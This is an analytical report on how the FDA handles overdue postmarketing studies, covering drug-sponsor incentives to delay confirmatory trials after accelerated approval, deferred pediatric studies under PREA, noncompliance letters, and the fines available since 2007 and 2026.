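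A trial can also finish on time because the question it was designed to answer is easy. Ravi Parikh, a cancer specialist at Emory University, and a colleague studied the wording of the FDA's requirements. They found that sponsors were more likely to meet a requirement on time when it was less rigorous and let them measure something other than survival or the time until the cancer progressed, Precision Medicine Online reports. Patients may learn less from such a trial than from a late one that measured survival.

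### Why sponsors say they fall behind

The most common reason given for delays is difficulty enrolling patients. A confirmatory trial usually assigns patients at random to the new drug or an older treatment. Before approval, joining the trial may be a patient's only chance of getting the new drug. After approval, a doctor can prescribe it, while joining the trial means extra blood tests and scans and a chance of receiving the older treatment. Lola Fashoyin-Aje, a former FDA cancer official now at the research company Parexel, told Precision Medicine Online that it may be unrealistic to expect seriously ill people to accept this. Regulators made the same point in *Towards a coordinated approach for managing accelerated patient access*, a report on an international workshop, and added that a delay does not always mean the company has failed to comply. Enrollment is even harder for rare diseases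 because there are few patients. This difficulty is also the best argument for starting early, because a sponsor that fills its trial before approval doesn't have to recruit patients who could get the drug by prescription.

Enrollment can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the best drugs should have the slowest trials, since their patients have the most to lose from getting the older treatment, but Tibau and colleagues found the opposite. The sponsors of the best drugs may have mostly finished enrolling by the time of approval, but the published comparisons don't show whether they had.

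Sponsors also face more ordinary difficulties. Fashoyin-Aje said that some companies, often small ones short of money, had not planned ahead for the confirmatory trial. Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag* reports that the Inspector General's 2022 review also identified advances in the standard of care and the ownership of drug applications as challenges. If a better treatment arrives during a trial, the trial may be comparing the new drug with a treatment doctors no longer use. Sometimes the sponsor gives up, as Roche did in 2023 when it stopped selling Gavreto for one type of thyroid cancer, saying that the trial was not feasible.

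Reasons like these would justify longer deadlines or looser terms for the hardest trials. But in Parikh's analysis, the FDA's leniency looked "a bit random" and did not seem to depend on how rare the disease was or how hard recruitment was likely to be.

### Trials begun since the 2022 reforms

Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* provides the most direct evidence since the reforms. It looked at the 11 novel drugs and biologics that received accelerated approval in 2023. All but one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had confirmatory studies under way or complete at approval. Pink Sheet credits the change in the law, but the earlier trend would produce about the same result. IntuitionLabs cites an early-start rate of 85% for cancer approvals since 2014. If each drug had that chance of an early start, a group of 11 would include ten or more early starters about half the time.

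In *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2024) examined 52 accelerated approvals for "breakthrough" drugs, whose early results had suggested a substantial improvement over existing treatments. By January 2024, sponsors had fulfilled 26 of the postmarketing requirements, in a median of 27.6 months. Another seven studies had not begun, a median of 13.3 months after approval, and at least two of those approvals dated from 2023. This less encouraging count is hard to reconcile with Pink Sheet's, though some of the seven studies may have started without the FDA updating their status.

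Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals up to December 2024, of which 110 were still awaiting confirmation. The group, which advocates for faster access to cancer drugs, infers that most of the 110 are progressing as expected because 87 were less than five years old. But 49 were more than four years old, and by the group's own figures the median time to full approval is under four years in every disease category. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that 67 of 161 US cancer approvals based on trials with no comparison group were still awaiting confirmation at the end of August 2025.

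None of these counts can show whether the reforms have made trials more punctual. If the median deadline is still 3.5 years after approval, about half of the trials for drugs approved in mid-2023 will not be due until 2027 or later.

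## Why companies lose the incentive to finish once they can sell

Before approval, a drug company loses money every month that its trial runs late, because it can't sell the drug until the trial is over. Xu, Zhao and Petruzzi (2020), in *Inducing Compliance with Post-Market Studies for Drugs under FDA’s Accelerated Approval Pathway*, quote an industry estimate from 2004 that each extra day in trials costs the manufacturer between $600,000 for a niche drug and $8 million for a blockbuster. Accelerated approval removes most of that pressure by letting the company start selling before it finishes the confirmatory trial. The company must then pay for a trial that will let it keep selling the drug if the result is good but may force it to stop if the result is bad.

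A manager acting in good faith who ranks projects by what they will earn would put the confirmatory trial near the bottom of the list, even while expecting the drug to work.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can finish its confirmatory trial on time or d months late. The other quantities are:

- s, the chance of a good result
- m, the monthly profit that the company would lose after a bad result
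- g, the extra monthly profit that a good result would bring
- q, the chance that a regulator punishes the delay
- F, the size of the penalty

A company that finishes on time has a chance s of earning g for d extra months, and a chance 1 − s of losing m for the same months. It also avoids an expected penalty of q·F. Ignoring the cost of the trial itself, finishing on time pays only if

s·g·d + q·F > (1 − s)·m·d

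Suppose a company thinks its study has a 60% chance of a good result, which would earn it an extra $1 million a month, and a 40% chance of a bad one, which would lose it $10 million a month. It could also delay the study by 24 months. The expected gain from finishing on time is 0.6 × $1 million × 24, or $14.4 million, and the expected loss is 0.4 × $10 million × 24, or $96 million. Unless the expected penalty for delay exceeds the difference, $81.6 million, the company does better by finishing two years late, even though it thinks the drug will probably succeed.

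If the company could not sell the drug until the same trial succeeded, each month of delay would cost it an expected $6.6 million (0.6 × $11 million). After accelerated approval, each month of delay is worth $3.4 million to it. The difference is $10 million a month, which is the profit the company can earn by selling the drug before the trial produces a result.

The table shows how the gap moves when the example changes, with no penalty in any row.

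| Version of the example | Expected gain from finishing on time | Expected loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $14.4m | $96m | $81.6m |
| Chance of a good result is 90% | $21.6m | $24m | $2.4m |
| Profit at risk is $20m a month | $14.4m | $192m | $177.6m |
| Confirmation adds $5m a month | $72m | $96m | $24m |
| Delay can last only 12 months | $7.2m | $48m | $40.8m |
| Payers hold back $3.4m a month until confirmation | $63.4m | $63.4m | None |

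A fixed fine works badly. Even if the company is sure to pay it, a $10 million fine outweighs the gain from less than three months of delay, and the more the drug earns, the less the fine matters. If the company puts the chance of punishment at one in ten, the fine has to be $816 million to deter delay. A penalty that grows with revenue and time works better. Taking 34% of the profit from each overdue month is enough if the company is sure to pay, but once the chance of punishment falls below about one in three, even taking all of that profit is too little.

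Payment can close the gap in two ways. A reward alone has to raise the company's profit by about $6.7 million a month after a good result. Withholding $3.4 million a month until the good result arrives, then restoring it, has the same effect because the company has less to lose and more to gain. But some companies might not develop the drug at all if it earned a third less in its first years.

If a company owes a refund only when its trial fails, the refund can discourage it from finishing, because it never has to repay if the trial never ends. The refund therefore also has to apply when a trial misses its deadline.

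Starting the trial before approval also narrows the gap, because by then the company has already spent much of the money and has less left to put off. If a nearly complete trial could be delayed by only three months, the gap in the example would be $10.2 million.

### How realistic are the numbers?

The 60% is probably a little low. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) followed 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020 in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*. By November 2024, 51 had won full approval, 16 had been withdrawn and 23 were still pending. The eventual success rate will therefore be between 57% and 82%. At 82%, the gap in the example would still be about $23.5 million.

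The profit at risk appears large enough to weaken a company's incentive to finish its studies. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to these drugs cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, including $2.9 billion for the 16 withdrawn indications. That averages about $180 million per indication from a single payer. These figures measure spending rather than profit, but they give some idea of how much an earlier negative result would have cost the companies.

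A bad result often doesn't end sales at once, though the example assumes it does. Makena stayed on sale for years after its trial failed. A drug may also have other approved uses. Atezolizumab and durvalumab, two cancer drugs, lost their original indications after failed trials but remained on sale for others, according to *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (Skydel, Egilman and colleagues, 2022). The company risks the profit from one use of the drug, so a small company with one product and one indication has more to fear from a trial than a large company whose drug treats ten cancers.

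The example also ignores the trial's cost, which can matter a lot. *From Signal to Certainty*, a paper on trials in lung disease, puts the median cost of a pivotal trial at about $19 million, rising to as much as $77.2 million for trials with more than 1,000 patients. If a drug has modest sales, that cost alone may be enough reason for the company to delay the trial.

### What economic models add

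Xu and colleagues built a fuller model in which the company pays to recruit patients, its patent eventually expires, and the FDA takes an unpredictable amount of time to remove a drug whose study is overdue. They fitted it to ProAmatine, a drug for low blood pressure that received accelerated approval in 1996. Two decades later, the drug still had no completed confirmatory study, even after the FDA offered three more years of patent protection.

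In this model a company makes either a substantial effort or none. A half-hearted trial is the worst option because it costs money and has little chance of meeting the deadline. That may help explain why some studies never start. If the deadline is too close, the company gives up because meeting it costs too much, and if it is too distant, the patent will have almost run out by the time a good result could raise sales.

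The chance that the company does the study depends heavily on how fast the FDA can withdraw the drug:

| Average time to withdraw an overdue drug | Chance of compliance if the drug has a 75% chance of success | If it has an 85% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal is impossible | 19.5% | 34.7% |
| Two years | 51.3% | 65.8% |
| One year | 64.9% | 79.3% |
| Immediate | 84.3% | 99.0% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because Xu and colleagues had no data on the study's cost. They instead assumed a range of costs in which a company with the lowest cost would always comply and one with the highest never would. The direction of the results is therefore more trustworthy than the numbers. The researchers also propose that companies pay the FDA a lower fee if they accept an earlier deadline, but by their own calculations a single well-chosen deadline produces the same rate of compliance. Offering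 a choice of fees and deadlines mostly makes the companies that do comply finish sooner.

ProAmatine also shows that the cost of a trial, and not only fear of a bad result, can stop a company from finishing it. Xu and colleagues assume that full approval would have raised the drug's yearly sales from $19.8 million to $37 million. The $37 million estimate is rough because it includes a rival drug's sales, so the reward may have been smaller. If sales would have risen to $37 million and the chance of success was 85%, the simple inequality implies that the company should have finished without any threat. In the researchers' model it often doesn't, because recruiting 405 patients in about four years could cost from $10 million to $87 million.

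Other economists have studied what a regulator can do when the company controls the evidence. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) describes an unregulated company that earns the same whether its product is good or bad for society, so it launches at once and never withdraws. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026), which includes AI companies among its examples, adds a problem with fines. Regulators usually need proof of harm before they can fine a company. If the product may stay on sale while its harm is unknown, a company that investigates can only produce the evidence for its own fine. A regulator that can ban the product without proof gives the company a reason to investigate, provided that the fine for a known harm wouldn't take all the profit anyway.

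For postponed studies, this suggests that regulators should penalize companies for missing results, not only for bad ones. It is less certain whether a regulator will carry out such a threat. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, work out when a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision, given that undoing an approved activity is costly. A company that expects the FDA to avoid that cost by leaving its drug on the market has less reason to fear missing the deadline.

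Subsidies are another possibility. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes a scheme in which the regulator pays part of the cost of a trial before approval, when the developer already has a direct financial reason to run one. After approval, the developer has less reason to run the trial, so a subsidy would have to do more. In the worked example, paying the full cost of a typical $19 million trial would leave the $81.6 million gap unchanged, because the gap doesn't include the cost of the trial. If someone else ran the trial, the company could not slow it down. Xu and colleagues calculate that a regulator who was as efficient as the manufacturer and very concerned about ineffective drugs would finish ProAmatine's study in 3.4 years on average. The manufacturer would take 4.1 years, even with the regulator checking its effort.

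### Does confirmation bring in more money?

The answer depends on whether one looks at prices or total spending. In *Accelerated Approval Of Cancer Drugs*, Frank, Shahzad and Emanuel tested whether buyers pay more for a drug once a trial has confirmed its benefit. They followed 16 cancer drugs that doctors administer and Medicare covers. RAPS reports that the average price rose by 0.65% after a positive trial, which was not statistically significant, and fell after a negative one. Pink Sheet summarized the finding in its title, *Accelerated Approval Price Trends Show Sponsors Can ‘Lose But Not Win’*. The study included too few drugs to rule out a moderate increase, but if the true increase is near 0.65%, the 10% gain in the worked example looks too high.

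A company can also profit from confirmation by selling more of the drug at the same price. Skydel and colleagues found that median yearly Medicare and Medicaid spending on 22 drugs rose from $35.0 million before full approval to $199.0 million after it. If confirmation caused even a fifth of that increase, the added spending would nearly equal the earlier total, and companies would have good reason to finish their studies quickly.

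Much of the rise probably has other causes. Sales of a new drug tend to grow for years as doctors get used to it, and the period before full approval includes the first months on the market. Drugs also gain new uses, and 77% of the fully approved drugs had gained at least one further indication, compared with 19% of the rest. The median time was 25 months to a first extra indication and 28 months to full approval, so many companies evidently did not have to wait for full approval to add an indication.

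Among the five fully approved drugs with no extra indications, median yearly spending still rose from $6.2 million to $18.0 million. Extra indications can't explain that rise, but the ordinary growth of a new drug could. A better test would compare confirmed and unconfirmed drugs of the same age and with the same early sales, to see whether their sales diverge when the results come out. Until someone does that, the evidence on prices supports a small g, but the evidence on spending doesn't rule out a large one.

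### Why most companies finish anyway

More than half of the indications that Naci and colleagues followed won full approval, so something besides the inequality must be leading companies to finish their studies. If only the inequality mattered, a company that gained from two years of delay would gain even more from never finishing.

The prospect of wider use is probably the strongest remaining incentive to finish a study. Drugs with extra indications accounted for 92% of the spending that Skydel and colleagues counted. If one trial can both satisfy the FDA and open a larger market, the company has a commercial reason to pay for it, so the incentive is weakest for drugs with no larger market to reach.

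A company that plans to bring more drugs to the FDA also has a reputation to protect. How much this matters depends on whether the FDA counts a late study against the company's next application, and in at least one case it apparently did not. The National Center for Health Research complained that the maker of eteplirsen, the Duchenne drug approved in 2016, did not start its required study until 2020. The FDA extended the deadline to 2024 and meanwhile gave accelerated approval to three more of the company's drugs.

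Insurers could demand results before paying, but the biggest American payers have limited freedom to do so. Medicaid generally has to cover FDA-approved drugs, and Medicare has to cover certain classes, including cancer drugs. Skydel and colleagues mention proposals to exempt unconfirmed drugs from these rules or to recover payments after a failed trial. Naci and colleagues suggest lower Medicare payments until a drug has shown its benefit, and Tibau and colleagues suggest tying payment to the FDA's study deadlines. The ASCO Post's *Oncology Drugs With Accelerated Approval* describes a stricter version, in which the company would receive only its manufacturing cost plus a markup while the benefit was unconfirmed.

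Competition can strengthen or weaken the incentive to finish a trial. If a rival's trial succeeds first, doctors may switch to the drug with the better evidence, and the company that waited loses sales. But Figueroa and colleagues find that companies racing for the same market each spend less on investigating harm, because spending more would weaken their competitive position. Total spending can still rise because more companies are investigating.

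The threat of lawsuits gives companies a weaker incentive to finish their trials than it might seem. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval does not protect a drug's maker from liability claims under state law, but Henry and colleagues describe liability as rare for pharmaceuticals. Lawsuits are also poorly suited to enforcing confirmatory trials, because many of these trials test whether a drug works, and a patient who took a useless but harmless drug has a harder case than one who was injured. A company that expects to pay for any harm, whether or not it investigated, has good reason to investigate early, but if claimants can win only with evidence from the company's own study, it has a reason not to run the study.

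### Stalling, neglect and real difficulty

A trial may be late because the company is stalling, because it has put its best people on something else, or because the trial is hard to do. Deshmukh and colleagues could not identify the reasons for delay from public data, and the incentive model doesn't identify them either. Researchers can still use the model to decide where to look, because the explanations lead to different predictions.

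| | Deliberate delay | Low priority | Real difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials most likely to be late | Those for profitable drugs with doubtful prospects | Those that promise the company little extra revenue | Those with few eligible patients |
| The company's other trials in the same disease | On time | On time if they could bring new sales | Also late |
| Effect of a small cost, such as a monthly public progress report | Little | Faster work | Little |

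Evidence suggests that trials for at least some drugs really are hard to finish. *Accelerated approval of cancer drugs* (2009), an older paper with almost the same title as Frank's, reports that confirmatory trials were nine times less likely to be completed for orphan indications, which are uses in rare diseases. Tibau and colleagues found a smaller difference, just short of statistical significance, among cancer indications that reached full approval. Those with orphan status took a median of 3.40 years, compared with 2.61 for the others. A shortage of patients would explain both findings, but so would a shortage of buyers, since a trial for a small market may never repay its cost.

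Better drugs tend to get through trials faster, but this could be because companies stall on worse drugs or because trials of worse drugs are harder to complete. Timing would be better evidence of stalling. If recruitment slowed soon after the company saw disappointing interim data, while its other trials in the same hospitals continued as before, stalling would be the most likely explanation.

The company holds most of this information. Xu and colleagues point out that the FDA usually can't verify how hard a sponsor is trying, and they find that checking its effort is most valuable when withdrawal is hardest to enforce. The useful records are ordinary ones that show how many hospitals have opened for enrollment, how many eligible patients doctors have approached, how many refused and why, and how much of the budget the company has spent. The Tavneos study, for example, had enrolled only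 21 of its 300 patients. The FDA would have reason to redesign it if hundreds of eligible patients had turned it down, but a new design would not address the problem if the company had opened enrollment at only a handful of hospitals.

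## When deadlines can be extended: postponed studies in children

Studies in children under the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA) are the only required studies whose due date resets when the FDA grants an extension. Even so, they made up more than half of the off-schedule requirements in September 2024 (252 of 489).

### Why the studies come after approval

PREA covers more than new medicines. It applies when a sponsor seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or route of administration, unless the use has orphan status (Karst, 2026, *The Dark Side of PREA*). A company that turns an old painkiller into a syrup can therefore be required to study the syrup in children.

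The FDA usually defers these studies so that adults can get a finished drug while the agency reviews the safety data it wants before children take it.

The deadlines for these studies are long. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, which followed novel drugs approved from 2011 to 2023, found that the average deadline was 5.6 years after approval. The average was 6.5 years for studies of whether a drug works and 3.2 years for studies of how the body handles it. Children with a given disease are often few and vary widely in age. As with confirmatory trials, recruitment is also harder once doctors can prescribe the drug.

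### How a deadline moves

When the FDA defers a study, it sets a date for the final report. A sponsor that needs more time must request an extension at least 90 days before that date and send supporting material. The reasons for the deferral must also still apply. The FDA can also extend a deadline on its own initiative, and a study can get several extensions.

The FDA grants about 70% of extension requests, according to *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, and by 2023 it had granted more than 700. Its public tracking sheet lists only vague reasons, such as "delays involving study participants, sites, and/or management".

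The 90-day rule is also weaker than it looks. A sponsor that misses its deadline gets a public letter, but it can request an extension in its reply. FDA's list of these letters, *Non-Compliance Letters under 505B(d)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, has 21 entries where an extension followed the letter. The maker of Arakoda, a malaria drug, got an extension two days after its letter, although the list records no reply from the company.

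Counting extended deadlines instead of original ones could more than triple the share of studies reported as on time. The cohort of novel drugs included 222 studies due by the end of 2024. Sponsors finished 54 of them (24%) by the original date. Another 126 had received an extension or a replacement study with a later date, which added 2.9 years on average. If all 126 had met their new dates, 81% of the studies would have counted as on time. The real figure is certainly lower, because some sponsors miss the second date too.

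*Characteristics of Postmarketing Studies for Vaccines* (Moneer, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examined 45 PREA studies for vaccines approved between 2006 and 2020 and found that the FDA listed none as delayed. This unusually good record may mean that vaccine makers are more punctual, since children are a large part of their market. But a study can also avoid being listed as delayed because the FDA extended its deadline, and the published counts don't separate those studies from the ones that kept to their original schedule.

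In the FDA's 2024 figures, biological products, a group that includes vaccines, were also off schedule much less often. Of their 144 open PREA studies, 17 were off schedule (12%), compared with 235 of 476 (49%) for other drugs. Part of the gap may come from new versions of old medicines, whose makers may have little to gain from a trial in children. The FDA's letters concern many of these products, including oxycodone solutions, phenylephrine injections and a type of Advil tablet.

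### How many studies get done

Sponsors had completed 122 of the 222 studies (55%) by the end of 2024, 68 of them after the original deadline. The table compares what the original deadlines implied with what happened.

| Years after approval | Studies due to be finished | Studies finished | Drugs due to have all studies finished | Drugs with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 25% | 31% | 15% |
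| 10 | 92% | 60% | 90% | 53% |

The label tells doctors whether a drug works in children and what dose to give. Sponsors must add the study results to it whether they are good or bad. Of the 117 drugs whose studies had come due, 64 had new information for children on the label. Of those 64, 45 were approved for children for the first time, 12 were approved for a wider age range, and seven had a statement that the drug had not proved safe or effective in children.

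Negative findings took the longest to reach drug labels, an average of 8.3 years, compared with 5.7 years for first approvals for children. Seven drugs are too few to establish the cause, and the failed studies may have been harder to run. But the gap is consistent with drug companies' incentives, because a good result opens a new market, while a bad one can only reduce the prescriptions doctors already write for children.

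Sponsors finished 71% of the studies of how the body handles a drug but only 47% of those testing whether it works. Completion rates did not clearly differ by the children's age, which is surprising if recruiting young children is the main obstacle, though some age groups were small.

Other cohorts look worse mostly because researchers followed them for less time. In a 2024 study of drugs approved between 2015 and 2021, reported by RAPS, 53% of the drugs with PREA requirements still had studies under way after a median of 5.6 years. Completion rates measured by the same method after five years were similar, at 27% of studies for drugs approved from 2007 to 2014 and 25% for the newer cohort.

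Some requirements end without a study. The FDA approved rolapitant in 2015 for adults with nausea from chemotherapy and required two studies in children. It modified both requirements in 2019 and released the sponsor from them in 2020, without replacing them or publicly explaining why. An auditor who looked only at open studies in 2021 would have found no overdue rolapitant studies and no sign that the FDA had ever required the two in children.

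### The public letters

Since 2013 the FDA has had to send a noncompliance letter to any sponsor that fails to submit a required study in children on time. In the letter, the FDA must identify the failure and require a written reply within 45 days. Sixty days after sending it, the FDA publishes the letter and the reply on its website, with trade secrets removed. It also informs its Pediatric Advisory Committee. A sponsor that asked for an extension or a waiver by the due date gets no letter unless the FDA refuses the request.

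The letters therefore show that a sponsor failed to get an extension as well as failed to finish on time. When the FDA published letters to three sponsors in August 2013, it had already extended deadlines for more than 70 other firms, according to Pink Sheet's *Pediatric Studies Delayed Mostly By FDA Red Tape, Companies Say* (2013). The FDA's page of letters did not include those firms, however long their studies took.

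The FDA's list had 207 entries by August 12, 2026.

| Outcome shown on the list | Letters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 34 | 16% |
| Released, with no replacement | 12 | 6% |
| Released and replaced with a new requirement | 9 | 4% |
| Deadline extended | 21 | 10% |
| Sponsor had not paid the FDA's fee | 2 | 1% |
| No outcome shown | 129 | 62% |

None of the 27 letters from 2019 and 2020 has a recorded outcome, so it seems that nobody updated the column, and the 129 can't be read as a count of unfinished studies. The 26 letters from 2013 are probably a better guide. Of those, 13 ended with the study fulfilled and five with the sponsor released, one sponsor had not paid its fee, and seven have no recorded outcome. The list is also incomplete, because the FDA's biologics center keeps a separate page (FDA's *PREA Non-Compliance Letters*).

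About 20 entries record that the sponsor never replied. Some products appear more than once. Trulance, a constipation drug, received letters in 2020, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and the FDA extended a deadline three weeks after the fourth. The list doesn't show whether all four letters concerned one study, but if they did, a study that was already overdue in 2020 went back to being on schedule. Duobrii, a skin lotion, received a letter in April 2025, extensions in October 2025 and January 2026, and another letter in June 2026.

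### Does publicity speed anything up?

In *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025) followed 137 studies for drugs approved between 2015 and 2019. Sponsors fell behind on 65, and the FDA sent letters about nine. Sponsors later completed two of those nine, while the other seven were still delayed a median of 4.1 years after the letter. Kids v Cancer, an advocacy group that wanted stronger penalties, counted 82 instances of noncompliance (67%) that remained unresolved and found that late studies were overdue by an average of 4.4 years.

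Two completions out of nine is a poor record, but it doesn't prove that the letters have no effect. They go to sponsors that missed the final deadline and had no extension, so these studies were probably in worse trouble than most. Nobody has compared them with similar overdue studies that got no letter, so we can't tell whether more or fewer would have been completed without the letters.

The successes are equally hard to attribute to the letters. Among the 34 fulfilled entries, the median time from letter to fulfillment was about 18 months, far less than a trial in children usually takes. Four of them, for the flu drug Xofluza and the hepatitis C drugs Harvoni and Sovaldi, took seven months. The FDA can need most of that time to review a submission, so the sponsors must have already started these studies and had results nearly ready when the letters arrived. At most, the letters might have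 made them file sooner.

Researchers may be able to find out, because the FDA has sent letters very unevenly. The list has six from 2022 and 36 from 2024, and *After Months of Silence, FDA Returns to 'Name and Shame' Strategy* (Gaffney, 2014) reported that postings had almost stopped after the page's launch. If these swings reflect the agency's workload more than the sponsors' behavior, researchers could compare studies that came due in years with few letters to those that came due in years with many.

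So far, there is better evidence that the letters document failures than that they correct them. Their timing weakens both uses, because the FDA can't send a letter until the final deadline has passed, even though it tracks earlier milestones and often knows years before then that a study is in trouble.

### What Congress changed in 2026

Until 2026, the FDA had few options after sending a sponsor a letter about a missed study in children. It could declare the drug misbranded, meaning illegal to sell as labeled, and ask a court to stop sales or seize the stock. It could not fine the sponsor or withdraw the drug's approval over the missed study. Taking the drug off the market would have hurt the adults who were using it, so the available penalties were either trivial or far too severe.

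Bills to allow fines failed in 2023 and 2024. The change passed as part of the Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act, which the president signed on February 3, 2026 within a larger spending package, according to Rep. Michael McCaul's *President Trump Signs McCaul's Give Kids A Chance Act Into Law* (2026). Under the new wording, which Karst sets beside the old, the FDA can use the general penalties of US drug law, including fines, but only if the sponsor showed "a lack of due diligence". Before deciding that, the agency must send a noncompliance letter, allow 45 days for a reply and review any reply it gets. It can't impose these penalties over a drug that is no longer on the market, and it still can't withdraw an approval. Its reports to Congress must name each penalized drug and sponsor and give the amount.

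The change makes a letter necessary for any fine. But the standard is more lenient than the one for required safety studies, where a sponsor that misses its schedule is in violation unless it shows good cause. For studies in children, the FDA has to conclude that the sponsor wasn't trying, which will be hard to show when the sponsor holds most of the evidence about enrollment and effort.

It is too early to judge the results. The version of the bill printed in the Congressional Record (2025) allowed penalties only for failures occurring at least 180 days after enactment, which would mean from August 2, 2026. That wording leaves the oldest cases in doubt, because a sponsor whose study was due in 2020 could argue that its failure came before the cutoff. Extensions still matter more than fines, since the FDA can't penalize a sponsor with a new deadline until that date passes.

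Karst describes another way a company might avoid these studies. PREA doesn't apply to generic drug applications, so a company could seek approval for a generic copy of its own product, have the FDA withdraw the original approval, and keep selling the drug under the same brand name without ever studying it in children. The company would need new tests to show that the copy matches the original, but those are probably much cheaper than a trial in children. Karst knows of no case where the FDA has approved such a copy. When he asked the agency years ago, officials said it would probably accept the application for review, but that approval would raise a policy question it hadn't settled.

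## Penalties for a missed study and how often the FDA has used them

The FDA has been able to fine sponsors for missed safety studies since the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, but it does not appear to have ever used this power. It has been able to fine them for missed studies in children only since 2026.

### Before 2007

Until the 2007 Act, the FDA could require studies after approval only in children, for drugs given accelerated approval, and for drugs approved on animal data, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist* (2016). For other safety questions, it had to ask the company to agree to a study. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that about 90% of all postmarketing studies between 1990 and 2004 were commitments companies had agreed to.

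A company that broke such an agreement faced no fine. The FDA could press the company privately or try to take the drug off the market, a drastic response to a late report. In 2006 the Inspector General found that the agency could not readily tell whether studies were progressing and that checking on them was "not a top priority at FDA", according to FDAnews' *FDA Unlikely to Change Postmarket Policies Despite OIG Report*. That September the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, urged Congress to let the FDA impose severe punishments for broken commitments, according to FDAnews' *IOM Report Blasts FDA, Calls for More Postmarket Enforcement*.

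### What the 2007 Act added

Section 505(o)(3) lets the FDA order a safety study and hold the sponsor to a timetable. The sponsor usually proposes the dates, FDA reviewers check that they are early enough, and the agency puts the agreed timetable in a letter. The sponsor must then report on progress, including how many patients have enrolled if the study is a clinical trial. Missing a date or a report breaks the law unless the sponsor shows good cause, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that the sponsor was idle. From fiscal 2008 to 2014, the agency ordered 657 studies under this section, about half of all the PMRs it set for drugs other than biological products.

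A violation makes the drug misbranded and illegal to ship across state lines, which in principle puts all of its US sales at risk. The sponsor can also face fines, which the FDA sets out in draft guidance from July 2023. The basic fine is up to $250,000 per violation, with a limit of $1 million for all violations in one proceeding. A sponsor that stays in violation after written notice owes $250,000 for the first 30 days. The amount then doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million for any 30-day period and $10 million in a single proceeding. The FDA has to consider whether the sponsor is trying to correct the violation.

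The doubling stops after 90 days, when a sponsor would owe a total of $1.75 million. It would owe another $1 million for each 30 days after that, reaching the $10 million cap about 11 months after the notice. Further delay would not increase the fine in that proceeding. These are the amounts in the statute. Federal agencies adjust their fines for inflation, and the rise in consumer prices since 2007 would make the current figures roughly 50% higher.

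Even the adjusted fine is too small to deter delay on a profitable drug. The company in the earlier worked example gained $3.4 million from each month of delay, more than twice what the fine would cost it. But for a product with small sales, $1 million a month could easily be enough.

### What counts as good cause

The FDA took almost 16 years to publish a detailed explanation of "good cause," and its website still marks the 2023 guidance as a draft that is not for implementation. Under the draft, a sponsor must show that the cause of the delay was directly related to the missed date, was outside the sponsor's control, and could not reasonably have been anticipated when the timetable was set. The FDA will generally not find good cause if any of these conditions is unmet or if the sponsor gives no explanation. The guidance gives examples for each date in the timetable.

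| Date missed | Probably good cause | Probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Final protocol | The sponsor sent a complete protocol early and the FDA was slow to agree to it | The study costs too much, or the drug's new owner didn't know about it |
| Study completion | A newly discovered side effect or a new rival treatment made patients harder to recruit | The sponsor couldn't recruit enough healthy volunteers |
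| Final report | Restrictions by a foreign agency unexpectedly held up the study | The employee responsible left, or routine analysis of the data ran late |

The condition about anticipation could rule out a common excuse. Sponsors of confirmatory trials often say that patients won't join once they can get the drug by prescription. The guidance doesn't cover those trials, but a sponsor that gave the same excuse for a safety trial would struggle to argue that it couldn't have anticipated the problem. The condition also makes the sponsor bear the risk of an optimistic timetable, which seems fair when the sponsor proposed the dates.

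When the FDA excuses a sponsor for missing a deadline, it holds the sponsor to a revised timetable but still labels the study delayed. The published number of delayed studies therefore includes an unknown number that the agency has excused.

### The known cases

The FDA has sent at least two warning letters over missed safety studies and at least two "untitled" letters, which it uses for less significant violations.

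Merck received the first warning letter in February 2012. *FDA Flexes New Enforcement Muscle* (Karst, 2012) describes what led to it. Some patients taking Merck's diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet had developed pancreatitis, so the FDA ordered a three-month study in diabetic rodents. The final protocol was due in June 2010 and the report a year later. Merck submitted results from other studies whose designs the FDA had not agreed to, and by the time of the letter its protocol was 20 months late. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes a case that matches this one but doesn't name the company. It counted seven written messages from the FDA before the warning, including three informal emails. Merck (2012) said publicly that it was confident it would meet the letter's deadlines. The FDA closed the matter a year after the warning and nearly three years after its first message about the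 study.

Perrigo received its untitled letter in 2018 over a testosterone gel. The FDA had told the makers of such products to study the risk of serious heart problems, and several joined together to do so. Perrigo neither joined them nor started its own study. After missing the protocol deadline, it asked the FDA to waive the requirement, arguing that the cost would be an "undue financial burden" and that its gel was equivalent to a generic. The FDA rejected both arguments, and its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, rebuked the company on Twitter, according to *FDA Cites Perrigo for Missing Postmarketing Requirement Deadline* (Mezher, 2018).

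The other warning letter, FDA's *Lymol Medical Corp* (2019), went to the maker of a sterile talc powder. In February 2018 the FDA had ordered the company to assess the risk from lead in the talc and to report by May. Lymol did not answer a notice in August, and the FDA sent a reminder in September and the warning in January 2019. In the warning, the FDA also asked Lymol to call the agency's drug shortages staff before doing anything that might disrupt the supply.

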